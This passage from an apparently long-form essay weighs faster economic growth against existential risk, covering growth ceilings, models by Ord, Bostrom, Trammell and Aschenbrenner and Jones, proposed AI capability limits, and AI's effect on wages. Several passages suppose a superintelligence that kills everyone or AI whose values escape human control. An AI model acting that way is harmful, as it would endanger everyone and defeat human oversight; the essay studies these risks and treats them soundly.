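A slower economy could stay below the ceiling for much longer. At 0.5% a year, it could grow for more than 30,000 years before it reached one world economy per atom. Expansion into space would then add resources, but only slowly. A civilisation spreading at a constant speed reaches a volume that grows with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years the volume grows by 0.3% a year, and after 10,000 years by 0.03%.

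Many readers felt that a limit thousands of years away didn't concern them. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky answers that he tries to look at history as an observer billions of years old would, and to such an observer the present growth rate has only just begun. A more practical answer is that faster growth would bring the limit closer. At 2% growth, even the lower ceiling in the table is 349 years away, so a government can reasonably ignore it. At 30%, it is 26 years away, within the lifetimes of people now alive.

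### What acceleration is worth if growth must end

Suppose that output can never exceed 1,000 times its present level and stays there once it arrives. An economy growing at 3% reaches that ceiling 115 years sooner than one growing at 2%. Once both have reached it, their output is identical. If the plateau lasts a million years, the faster economy spends about 0.01% more time there. Even an economy that reached the ceiling tomorrow would gain only 349 years over the one growing at 2%, or 0.035%. With the ceiling at 10⁷⁰ times today's output, moving from 2% to 3% growth brings it 2,700 years closer, still less than 0.3% of a million years.

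People living a century from now would be 2.7 times as rich in the faster economy as in the slower one, and the ceiling doesn't affect Cowen's reasons for wanting that for them. But it does mean that a small increase in growth won't keep becoming more important with time. The benefit stops growing after about three centuries and then makes up a shrinking share of the whole future.

A ceiling also makes the gain from faster growth easy to outweigh, which is why the focus shifts from speed to survival. If the faster route raised the chance of losing the plateau altogether by just over 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss would equal the gain.

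The conclusion depends on how long the plateau lasts, which gives Cowen a defence. Asked in the Conversations with Tyler interview whether the economy would one day level off because people had done everything possible, he said the world would end first. His best guess was that humanity would last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. The next table assumes the lower ceiling and that the world ends on the same date however fast the economy grows.

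| Civilisation ends after | Years at the ceiling with 2% growth | Years at the ceiling with 3% growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 151 | 266 | 76% |
| 10,000 years | 9,651 | 9,766 | 1.2% |
| 1 million years | 999,651 | 999,766 | 0.01% |

If Cowen's pessimism about how long civilisation will last is right, the speed of growth matters a lot, because there is little time to enjoy the result. He also says the main rival to his view is that the horizon is short, so there is no glorious future to outweigh the present. His case for faster growth is therefore strongest if civilisation lasts long enough for growth to compound, but not so long that it stops mattering when the benefits arrive.

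### Whether progress also brings the end closer

The table assumes a fixed end date. Toby Ord questioned that assumption in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). His earlier *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* draws the value of humanity as a curve over time and measures the value of the future as the area under it. If all kinds of progress jumped ahead by one year, the curve would move a year to the left. Since the curve mostly rises, each later year would be better than it would have been. But the curve ends at some point, and Ord asks whether that end would also come a year earlier.

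Take a future of four periods in which the quality of life is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and put progress one period ahead.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the advance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| With the advance, same end date | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| With the advance, end one period sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 9 |

If humanity will end on a fixed date, faster progress replaces a period at today's quality with one at the final quality. But if faster progress also brings the end forward by the same amount, humanity loses a period and gets nothing in return. Ord compares this with skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song.

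Faster progress wouldn't change when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, but it might bring forward nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or slow decay under too much bureaucracy. Ord doesn't judge which kind of end to humanity is more likely, and he says he isn't arguing against progress. He argues that histories of how much progress has improved life can't show whether faster progress is good, because they leave out its effect on how long humanity lasts.

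The two errors don't cost the same, however. Let p be the probability that the end date is fixed. Moving everything forward by a year then gains a year at the final quality with probability p, and loses a year at today's quality for certain. It is worth doing on average if

$$p > \frac{\text{quality of life today}}{\text{quality of life at the end}}$$

A 10% chance that the end date is fixed is enough to justify faster growth if life at the end will be ten times as good as now, but the chance has to be above 50% if life will be only twice as good. Cowen told Wiblin that he thought life could become about twice as good as today's and quite a bit longer, but not a hundred times as good. By that estimate, the case for faster growth requires roughly a 50% chance of a fixed date, though longer lives or more people would strengthen it.

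Cowen also expects war to bring about the end, and war fits neither of the pure cases. If the chance of a great war is constant each year, faster progress allows more good years before it happens. If the danger comes from weapons getting cheaper and easier to carry, which worries Cowen most, faster progress brings it closer. Ord recognises such mixed cases and asks economists to model them.

The argument for speed would hold under a positive discount rate, since people would get the good years sooner and care less about the missing one. Ord finds this troubling, because the case for progress would then rest on society's impatience. He thinks it would be better to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. But if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the rest must be worse than it first seemed, and the rest might include much of science and technology.

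### Delay and safety for people now alive

These calculations treat a person born in a million years as equal to someone alive today. For someone who cares only about people now alive, a delay of 115 years matters, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered the question from both points of view and reached opposite answers.

In a paper of 2003 he argued that, if future generations count equally, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. By contrast, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence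 would find medicines that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of people that age, they could expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any x below 97%. The figure is a break-even point for life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't recommend running such a risk. It also depends heavily on the medicine. If people gained only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33%. The benefit comes from longer life and hardly at all from higher output, so an AI boom that produced only more of today's goods would not justify the same gamble.

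People can also wait until the technology is safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of disaster but lets more people die of ordinary causes. If the years before superintelligence count for little next to the centuries after it, a simplified version of Bostrom's model gives a rule for when to stop waiting:

$$P^{*} = \frac{m}{m+s}$$

Here P* is the level of risk at which to go ahead, m is the yearly rate at which people die without superintelligence, and s is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With 40 years of life left, m is 2.5%. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work reduces it by 10% a year, people should wait about nine years, until the risk is down to 20%. At 50% a year, they should wait about five years. At 2% a year, they shouldn't wait at all, because they would die faster than the risk fell.

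Bostrom's fuller models show the same pattern. Most of the optimal delays are under ten years. If life afterwards is no better than now, discounting the future makes the delays longer, because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully using it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so on this reckoning has more to gain from speed than the average person, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom had meant to cover future generations too, but he explains in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left them out to keep the paper from growing even longer. He also warns that other factors would matter for an overall judgement. The omission leaves the overall answer open, because counting only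 people alive now favours haste, while counting future generations can justify waiting for millennia.

### Where advocates of progress and of safety part ways

Progress studies and effective altruism have argued about these questions for years. People in progress studies want to understand what causes scientific and economic progress so that the world can have more of it. People in effective altruism try to work out how to do the most good, and many have concluded that preventing existential catastrophe comes first. *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, a 2021 forum thread, compares humanity to people in a car. Everyone wants to travel, and to go faster if the car won't crash. The side focused on existential risk thinks the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before accelerating. The progress studies side thinks the car is already slowing down and that steering comes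 second.

A reply in the thread suggests that the two sides have different journeys in mind. One is a holiday, where time is short and every hour on the road counts, and the other is a family's permanent move, where the main concern is arriving alive. The same reply estimates that every ten million years of delay would lose about 1% of the future's value. Another participant guesses that work on AI safety could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by about three percentage points. If both figures are right, that work would be worth a delay of about thirty million years.

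Given numbers like these, advocates of progress have only a few ways to disagree, and the thread lists most of them. They can hold that the risk is tiny, or that nobody can reduce it. They can think that humanity will die out fairly soon whatever anyone does, which is close to Cowen's view. They can discount the future, or fear that a pause in growth would become permanent. Or they can argue that because people have different talents, some should work on growth even if safety matters more. Cowen told Wiblin that nuclear weapons were always his top issue and that he would gladly recommend work on them. But he said he didn't know what most people could do about them, whereas nearly anyone can do something for growth.

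In practice the two sides are closer. The opening post supports research on AI safety and stricter safety rules in biology laboratories, but objects to the idea that nobody should try to speed progress up. Several replies answer that few people in the other camp want to stop progress in general, and that this camp would slow particular technologies, such as those that could lead to biological weapons, and regards faster growth elsewhere as pleasant but not very important for the long run.

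In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford trace the disagreement to beliefs about how progress works. Crawford, who speaks for the progress movement, says that effective altruists see progress as almost unstoppable and think they might at best slow it a little and use the time to prevent disaster. He sees it as fragile because most inventive periods in history were short, and the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. If he is right, a deliberate pause could do far more harm than its planners intend.

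They also differ over uncertainty. Crawford says his side distrusts calculations about the distant future and would rather not name a probability when too much is unknown. Clara Collier, who speaks for effective altruism, shares some of his doubts about the million-year view, but argues that the worry about AI concerns the next few decades and rests on technology people can already examine. She adds that if nobody can say anything about where AI is going, nobody can rule out either a singularity or centuries of business as usual.

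Collier's main answer is that society can choose the order in which it develops technologies, as well as the speed. For example, it can try to develop vaccines before the tools for making biological weapons. Crawford agrees that this is possible, but he hears far more people recommend it in general than explain how to do it in a particular field. Without such detail, he says, the idea becomes a call to slow everything down. For AI, he would accept thorough testing before release and monitoring afterwards, but he opposes licences for chips or training runs and any agency that has to approve a system first.

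## Whether faster growth raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth might be good news. He had grown up thinking of growth as a large part of human welfare, and still did for any future without advanced AI. But he expected humanity's fate to depend on whether people developed AI whose goals stay good for them as it improves itself before they developed AI without that safeguard. He suspected that even ordinary growth, at 4% a year instead of 1%, would make the unsafe kind more likely to come first.

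### The race between safe and unsafe AI

Yudkowsky's reason was that some research is easier to divide among many workers than other research. Many teams can build an unsafe AI from separate pieces, and cheaper computers help them. A safe AI needs a theory of how a system can rewrite itself without changing its goals, and each insight in that theory depends on earlier ones. Suppose that at present effort unsafe AI is 40 years away and the safety theory is 30 years away, and that the number of researchers in both fields then doubles. If AI research divides perfectly (λ = 1), unsafe AI is now 20 years away. If safety research divides less well (λ = 0.5), the theory is 21 years away, so unsafe AI comes first.

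He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should take or avoid chances to speed up growth. He didn't propose slowing the economy, because any one person's effect on it would be tiny.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, accepted his other premises but thought growth would have the opposite effect. If output grows and population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would have done at the same time. Even self-driving cars and better coffee lids free up hours for thinking. Growth is then like having more time. It seems like having less only if it speeds up just other people's work, or most work but not thinking and preparing.

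Either argument could apply to AIs that do research, depending on whether the extra computing power is used to run more copies or to run each copy faster. A million more copies would mostly help with work that can be split among many researchers, as Yudkowsky feared. Copies that think a hundred times as fast would also get through a long chain of insights sooner, as Grace hoped.

Other participants doubted that general growth matters much to the race. A slump that leaves the proportions of research unchanged would only delay both kinds of AI. Research is also such a small part of world output that a cold war between the United States and China could slow growth and still speed up dangerous technology. Events since then support their view, as the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year while the world economy grows by about 3%.

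Slower growth could make the race more dangerous. One participant noted that chip research already had plenty of money while safety research didn't, so extra wealth might help safety research more. Others expected a stagnating society to become more bitter and more willing to gamble on new technology. One critic listed the claims Yudkowsky's argument depends on and put the chance that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a moon landing look impossible by listing every step on one route and ignoring the other routes. That is a fair objection to the critic's method, but the critic also thought the effect would be small even if the argument was right, and Yudkowsky had said much the same.

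### Dangers of our own making

Paul Christiano criticises a more common argument, that growth has made life better and helped societies cope with their problems, so more growth must improve the long-run future. He accepts that growth has improved life, and thinks most people underrate how much it could do for the next few generations. But he argues that since progress must level off eventually, faster progress mostly makes the same events happen sooner. If the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and everything since 1900 would have happened a hundred years earlier.

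Christiano's argument depends on where the dangers come from. If they arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on human progress, as asteroids do, it helps for humanity to be more advanced when they arrive. Christiano estimated the combined yearly chance of such events, including contact with aliens, at below 0.01%. A critic correctly replied that 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years, but getting to safety a year sooner removes only one year of exposure, or at most 0.01 percentage points of risk.

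People create nearly all the other dangers, so faster progress brings both the dangers and their remedies sooner. Christiano therefore thinks that changing which kinds of progress come first is about ten times as important as changing the overall speed. He guesses that advances in the social sciences help people solve problems faster than they create them, and that advances in the hard sciences do the reverse.

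On this account, an overall speed-up leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged only if each danger carries a fixed risk that people face once. Some dangers, such as nuclear weapons, last as long as the conditions that cause them, so getting through those conditions faster lowers the risk.

### Getting through a dangerous period sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the danger from having a technology state risk and the danger from developing it transition risk. For state risk, they add up the danger at each level of technology A:

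$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Here δ(A) is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe at technology level A, and Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. The chance of survival is e^(−X). Suppose the world needs a century of 2% growth to reach a safe level of technology, and the yearly risk until then is 0.1%. The total risk is then 9.5%. At 3% growth, reaching the safe level takes 67 years and the total risk is 6.5%. At 30% growth, it takes seven and a half years and the total risk is 0.8%.

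In this model, catastrophe would eventually be certain if growth stopped for good, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that sends the world back to 1924. Life may have been safer from year to year then, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

Nothing so far guarantees that a safe level of technology exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can buy safety by giving up consumption:

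$$\delta = k A^{a} x^{b}$$

where A is now the most that people could consume, x is the share they do consume, and k, a and b are positive constants. More technology is more dangerous, but b is larger than a, so a society that kept its consumption fixed and spent all further gains on safety would get safer. At first people consume everything and the danger rises. Once they are rich enough, extra consumption is worth little to them and staying alive is worth a lot, so they give up more and more consumption and the danger falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the pattern in which pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer.

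Whether the danger falls fast enough depends on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction has an upper limit. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving in the long run only if θ is above 1.

In their example, θ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year and today's risk is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is 65%. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If civilisation could otherwise last a million years, this would add about 7,000 years to its expected lifespan, a far greater benefit than getting rich ten years sooner.

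The example involves enormous sacrifices of consumption. In the long run, potential consumption grows by 2% a year but actual consumption grows by only 0.8%, so actual consumption as a share of potential consumption halves about every 58 years. By comparison, Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider that a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work with other aims.

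The same equations can describe extreme growth. If technology grew fifteen times as fast from now on, people would spend a fifteenth of the time at each level of technology, and the chance of survival would rise to at least 97%. But the risk would have to peak within two years, and the share that people consume would have to halve about every four years. For state risk, extreme growth therefore involves the same trade-off as ordinary growth, on a larger scale, only if governments can change course that quickly.

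### What could reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which faster growth leads to catastrophe. Suppose safety measures improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on technology, and cut the danger by a factor proportional to the square of the time elapsed. If technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to the square root of time, the total risk is finite. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows faster than in proportion to time, catastrophe is certain. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry that safety research can't keep pace.

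In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that countries take risks with dangerous technology because they fear falling behind their rivals, and that getting richer does not remove this fear. If he is right, wealth makes it easier for governments to fund safety but does not make them do so. The objection is serious because the fall in risk depends entirely on there being a single government with no rivals.

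Wealth also can't buy safety if people no longer control policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that AI systems' values might be fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to the risk, and people might then not take the measures the model relies on. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, called its conclusions "not very robust" because one simple formula represents everything that affects the danger.

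A reader in the 2019 discussion asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when many people expect AI to determine humanity's future within 20 to 100. The timescale matters. Over the next 25 years, the growing economy in the example faces a total risk of 3.2%, compared with 2.5% if growth stopped today. The stagnant economy's total risk would take about 430 years to reach 35%, the total the growing economy faces over all time. If the main danger is an AI that arrives within ten years, growth of 3% will have made people only a third richer by then, so their wealth will have had little time to change policy.

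A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* added that stagnation might be better if risk is low now but will peak at a very high level later. Permanent stagnation still ends in catastrophe in the model, but a pause need not be permanent. If the current risk is 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile if people can use the time to lower the later risk by more than that.

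### When speed itself is dangerous

Total transition risk, by contrast, may be the same at any speed of growth. If each new technology carries a fixed risk when people first try it (Christiano's neutral case), doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. But running several risky experiments at once could be more dangerous than running them in sequence, because people have less chance to learn from one before they start the next.

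Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, here called z. If safety policy stays fixed, speeding up progress by a factor of n multiplies X by n to the power z − 1. The table starts from a total risk of 10%.

| z | Total risk at twice the speed | Total risk at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (speed adds no danger) | 5% | 1% |
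| 0.5 | 7% | 3% |
| 1 (fixed risk per discovery) | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 28% |
| 2 | 19% | 65% |

Depending on z, the risk of catastrophe ranges from 5% to 19% at twice the speed, and from 1% to 65% at ten times the speed. Nobody has measured z, and we can learn little from growth of 2% or 3% about how dangerous growth of 30% would be. So even if the same equation applies to ordinary and extreme growth, z decides the outcome under extreme growth, whereas people could mostly ignore it before.

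A good safety policy can soften this. Once people are spending on safety, faster progress gives them reason to spend more, and in the model it can lower the total risk even when z is well above 1. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner get this result partly by assuming that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, whereas protective equipment has to be supplied to each laboratory.

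If both kinds of risk exist, some growth rate is the safest. Suppose living with existing technology carries a constant yearly risk and z is 2. If the two risks are equal at 2% growth, 2% is the safest rate. For 30% to be the safest, living with existing technology would have to be 225 times as dangerous as developing new technology at today's pace. In a revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

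In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. That version therefore doesn't support the claim in *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, that the revision shows caution should mean steering and never braking.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) fears that science will one day find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy method by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Without the prospect of superintelligence, he would probably leave that problem to future generations, because people have dealt surprisingly well with the dangers of technology so far. But superintelligence could bring such discoveries much sooner, and even a perfectly obedient one would be dangerous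 in the wrong hands. Whether a recipe is ruinous also depends on which defences people have built by then, so the most important question is whether defences speed up as much as discoveries.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises growth to a rate g but carries a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Another year of AI raises consumption by g. The expected loss is δ times the value of people's lives. Both the gain and the loss last for the whole future, so the length of the future cancels out, and society should stop using AI when

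$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, at a speed that depends on θ.

With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so AI is worth using until v has risen from 6 to 10. If θ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. v then reaches 10 after four and a half years, when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. The chance that everyone has died by then is 4.4%. If θ is 1, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three.

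The next table adds growth of 30% with the same yearly risk.

| θ | At 10% growth: rise in consumption | At 10% growth: total risk accepted | At 30% growth: rise in consumption | At 30% growth: total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 55 | 33% | × 26 billion | 55% |
| 2 | × 1.6 | 4.4% | × 4.4 | 4.8% |
| 3 | × 1.3 | 2.4% | × 2.2 | 2.5% |

If θ is 2 or more, tripling the growth rate makes people much richer by the time they stop, but hardly changes the total risk they should accept. If θ is 1, tripling it raises the acceptable total risk from a third to more than half. People should start at all only if the yearly risk is below a sixth of the growth rate. That limit is 0.3% for growth of 2%, 1.7% for 10% and 5% for 30%.

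People with different levels of consumption would also disagree about whether the same AI is worth the risk. With θ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept less than 0.8%.

In a second model, the AI poses a danger only when people first use it, and growth is permanently faster afterwards. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking when the alternative is ordinary growth of 2%.

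| θ | 10% growth | 30% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 63% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 27% |

With θ at 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit and Americans are already fairly close to it. Longer lives would raise the acceptable risk far more, from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can make up for a risk of death. In Jones's model, when θ is 2 or more, explosive growth therefore involves the same trade-off as ordinary growth with a slightly larger benefit, while a cure for ageing would bring a much larger benefit.

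Giving the future more weight pushes the acceptable risk of catastrophe toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because an almost endless future is at stake. But if AI does lengthen lives, the same weighting can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because every future generation would live longer too. The second result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would eventually halve the death rate anyway, AI would only bring that gain forward, and the case for accepting such a high risk would mostly disappear.

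Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it, which Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) includes. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected results a pause is best in some cases. Jones later calculated how much safety is worth. If people value a statistical life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. The calculation does not estimate how much safety the money would buy.

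### Waiting and learning

If people can learn over time whether a technology is harmful, they have a reason to hold back at first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and then faster. According to the published version, faster growth can call for slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity.

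Suppose using a technology is worth 1 this year, but there is a 5% chance it will turn out next year to have done irreversible damage worth ten times its productivity by then. If productivity stays at 1, the expected damage is 0.5, so people should adopt it now. If productivity triples within the year, the expected damage is 1.5, so they should wait a year to find out whether it is harmful. Extreme growth therefore differs from ordinary growth in more than size here, because it can reverse the decision.

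The result depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. If they can discover the harms only by using the technology, there is a case for adopting it faster, especially where they can reverse the decision. Companies don't bear all the damage they cause, so without regulation they adopt at the wrong pace. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough to correct this.

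Bostrom applies similar reasoning to superintelligence, but growth plays little part in his models. He finds that impatience lengthens the best delay if life after superintelligence is no better than now, but can shorten it if life will be much better.

Bostrom's rule for when to stop waiting, m/(m + s), also applies when the goal is humanity's survival, if m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes instead of the yearly death rate. Binder in effect did this in a 2021 model, which Bostrom cites. The next table compares the two goals, assuming an initial 50% risk that superintelligence kills everyone, a yearly death rate of 2.5% and a yearly background extinction risk of 0.1%.

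| Yearly fall in AI risk from safety work | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 2% | none | 117 years |

The disagreement between hurrying and waiting for decades can therefore come entirely from whose survival counts. It doesn't require different beliefs about AI.

### Limits set by capability

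Growth and danger need not arrive together, although in most of these models both result from the same progress. Jones notes in his 2026 essay that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. Growth accelerates only after machines have taken over nearly every link, but an attacker can do harm by breaking just one, for example by hacking the financial system. A limit on output could therefore come too late to prevent the harm, and it would also stop harmless growth.

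Limiting what AI can do avoids both problems. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and treats it as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and better evaluation of risks.

Several proposals of this kind appeared in late 2026. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would move over time, but a company could pass each one only after showing its safeguards were adequate. In effect, capability would advance only as fast as safety work allowed, which Yudkowsky feared growth would prevent.

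Such limits require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

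The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A speed limit makes most sense if z is above 1, meaning that the same progress is more dangerous when it happens over fewer years. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI software keeps tripling in efficiency each year, it will become about five times as efficient in that time.

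## Who gains, what is damaged, and how fast people can adjust

Growth can do serious harm without killing anyone. It can leave most people poorer, damage the environment, or change the world faster than people can adapt. Some critics raise these objections to growth of 2% a year, while others worry only about the much faster growth that AI might bring.

### When output rises and pay falls

Workers' total pay is output multiplied by the labour share, the fraction of income paid for work. Suppose output grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the labour share falls from 60% to 3%. Workers' total pay then falls from 60 to 30, while the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 970. A tenfold rise in output takes 116 years at 2% annual growth and less than nine years at 30%.

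A collapse in the labour share doesn't always lower pay. Trammell and Korinek model an economy where robots build robots and machines can fully replace people, and pay stays constant. Suppose workers produce 60 units of output and machines produce 40, and machine output doubles every three years. After 15 years, machines produce 1,280 units and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 4.5%, but workers still earn 60 units.

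Pay rises if machines are good but imperfect replacements for people, because plentiful machines then make human work more valuable. When only machines improve, wages in this model are proportional to

$$Y^{1/\sigma}$$

where Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between machines and people. If σ is 2, a hundredfold rise in output raises wages tenfold, even though the labour share falls from 60% to 6%.

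Wages can also fall, and Trammell and Korinek give several ways this could happen. In one, investors who can fund either robots or equipment for workers put less into equipment until both earn the same return. If equipment earns a third of the income from work that people do, a fourfold increase in robot productivity cuts wages in half. Wages recover only if the technology that people use improves at least half as fast as the robots.

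Land could have a similar effect, since a growing number of machine workers would share it with people. But if 5% of income goes to land, the effect of sharing it outweighs the benefit of plentiful machines only when σ is above 20, that is, when machines can replace people almost perfectly.

Wages might also rise for a long time before they fall. Automation has raised them for two centuries. As machines take over some tasks, people concentrate on the others and earn more. But if automation outpaces the supply of machines so far that people have to compete with machines for the same tasks, people can earn only what a machine would cost. Korinek and Suh calibrated a model of this process in 2024 and found that wages rose, fell, and then stagnated at a low level. People might still earn money in work where customers want a human being, such as childcare, sport or religious services, but we can't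 predict how much from economic theory.

Workers have mostly shared in the gains from 2% growth, because the labour share has been roughly stable and pay has kept up with output. The danger to them comes from machines that can replace people, and slow growth wouldn't remove it. Workers would be worse off if the labour share collapsed while output grew at only 2%.

### What it would cost to compensate workers

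The faster output grows, the smaller the share of it that workers need to stay as well off as they would have been without AI. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) calculates this over ten years, assuming that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of output. In the scenario with the most automation, growth is 10% and the labour share falls to 22.9%. The next table adds other growth rates, including 30%.

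| Growth per year | Output after ten years, compared with 2% growth | Labour share that keeps total pay unchanged | Transfer needed if the labour share falls to 22.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | the same | 60% | 37% of GDP |
| 5% | × 1.3 | 45% | 22% of GDP |
| 10% | × 2.1 | 28% | 5% of GDP |
| 30% | × 11 | 5% | none |

The post concludes that if AI produced very fast growth, it would be surprisingly cheap to compensate workers so that they were as well off as they would have been without AI. That is right, but the target is modest. At 30% growth, a labour share of 5% would be just enough to meet it, while the owners of capital would have about 27 times as much as they would otherwise.

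The total also doesn't show losses within the workforce. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year, while the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so under Marginal Revolution's method, no transfer would be due.

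But office workers, managers and other cognitive workers together earn 31% less, and nearly one in five of them is unemployed. Wages in all other occupations are 34% higher, because AI increases the demand for human work in those occupations without doing any of it. Compensating cognitive workers for their loss would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare. The economy could afford this, since income from capital is 81% higher, but Korinek and colleagues note that transfers of this size in response to technological change have no precedent. Workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports mostly went uncompensated.

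The result also depends on how fast businesses can add capital, because workers gain when they have more equipment to use. If the supply of capital responds freely to demand, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 30% higher than without AI. If it responds slowly, the average wage ends up 9% lower. Rapid automation can therefore hurt workers by giving investment less time to catch up than it would have if the same automation took decades.

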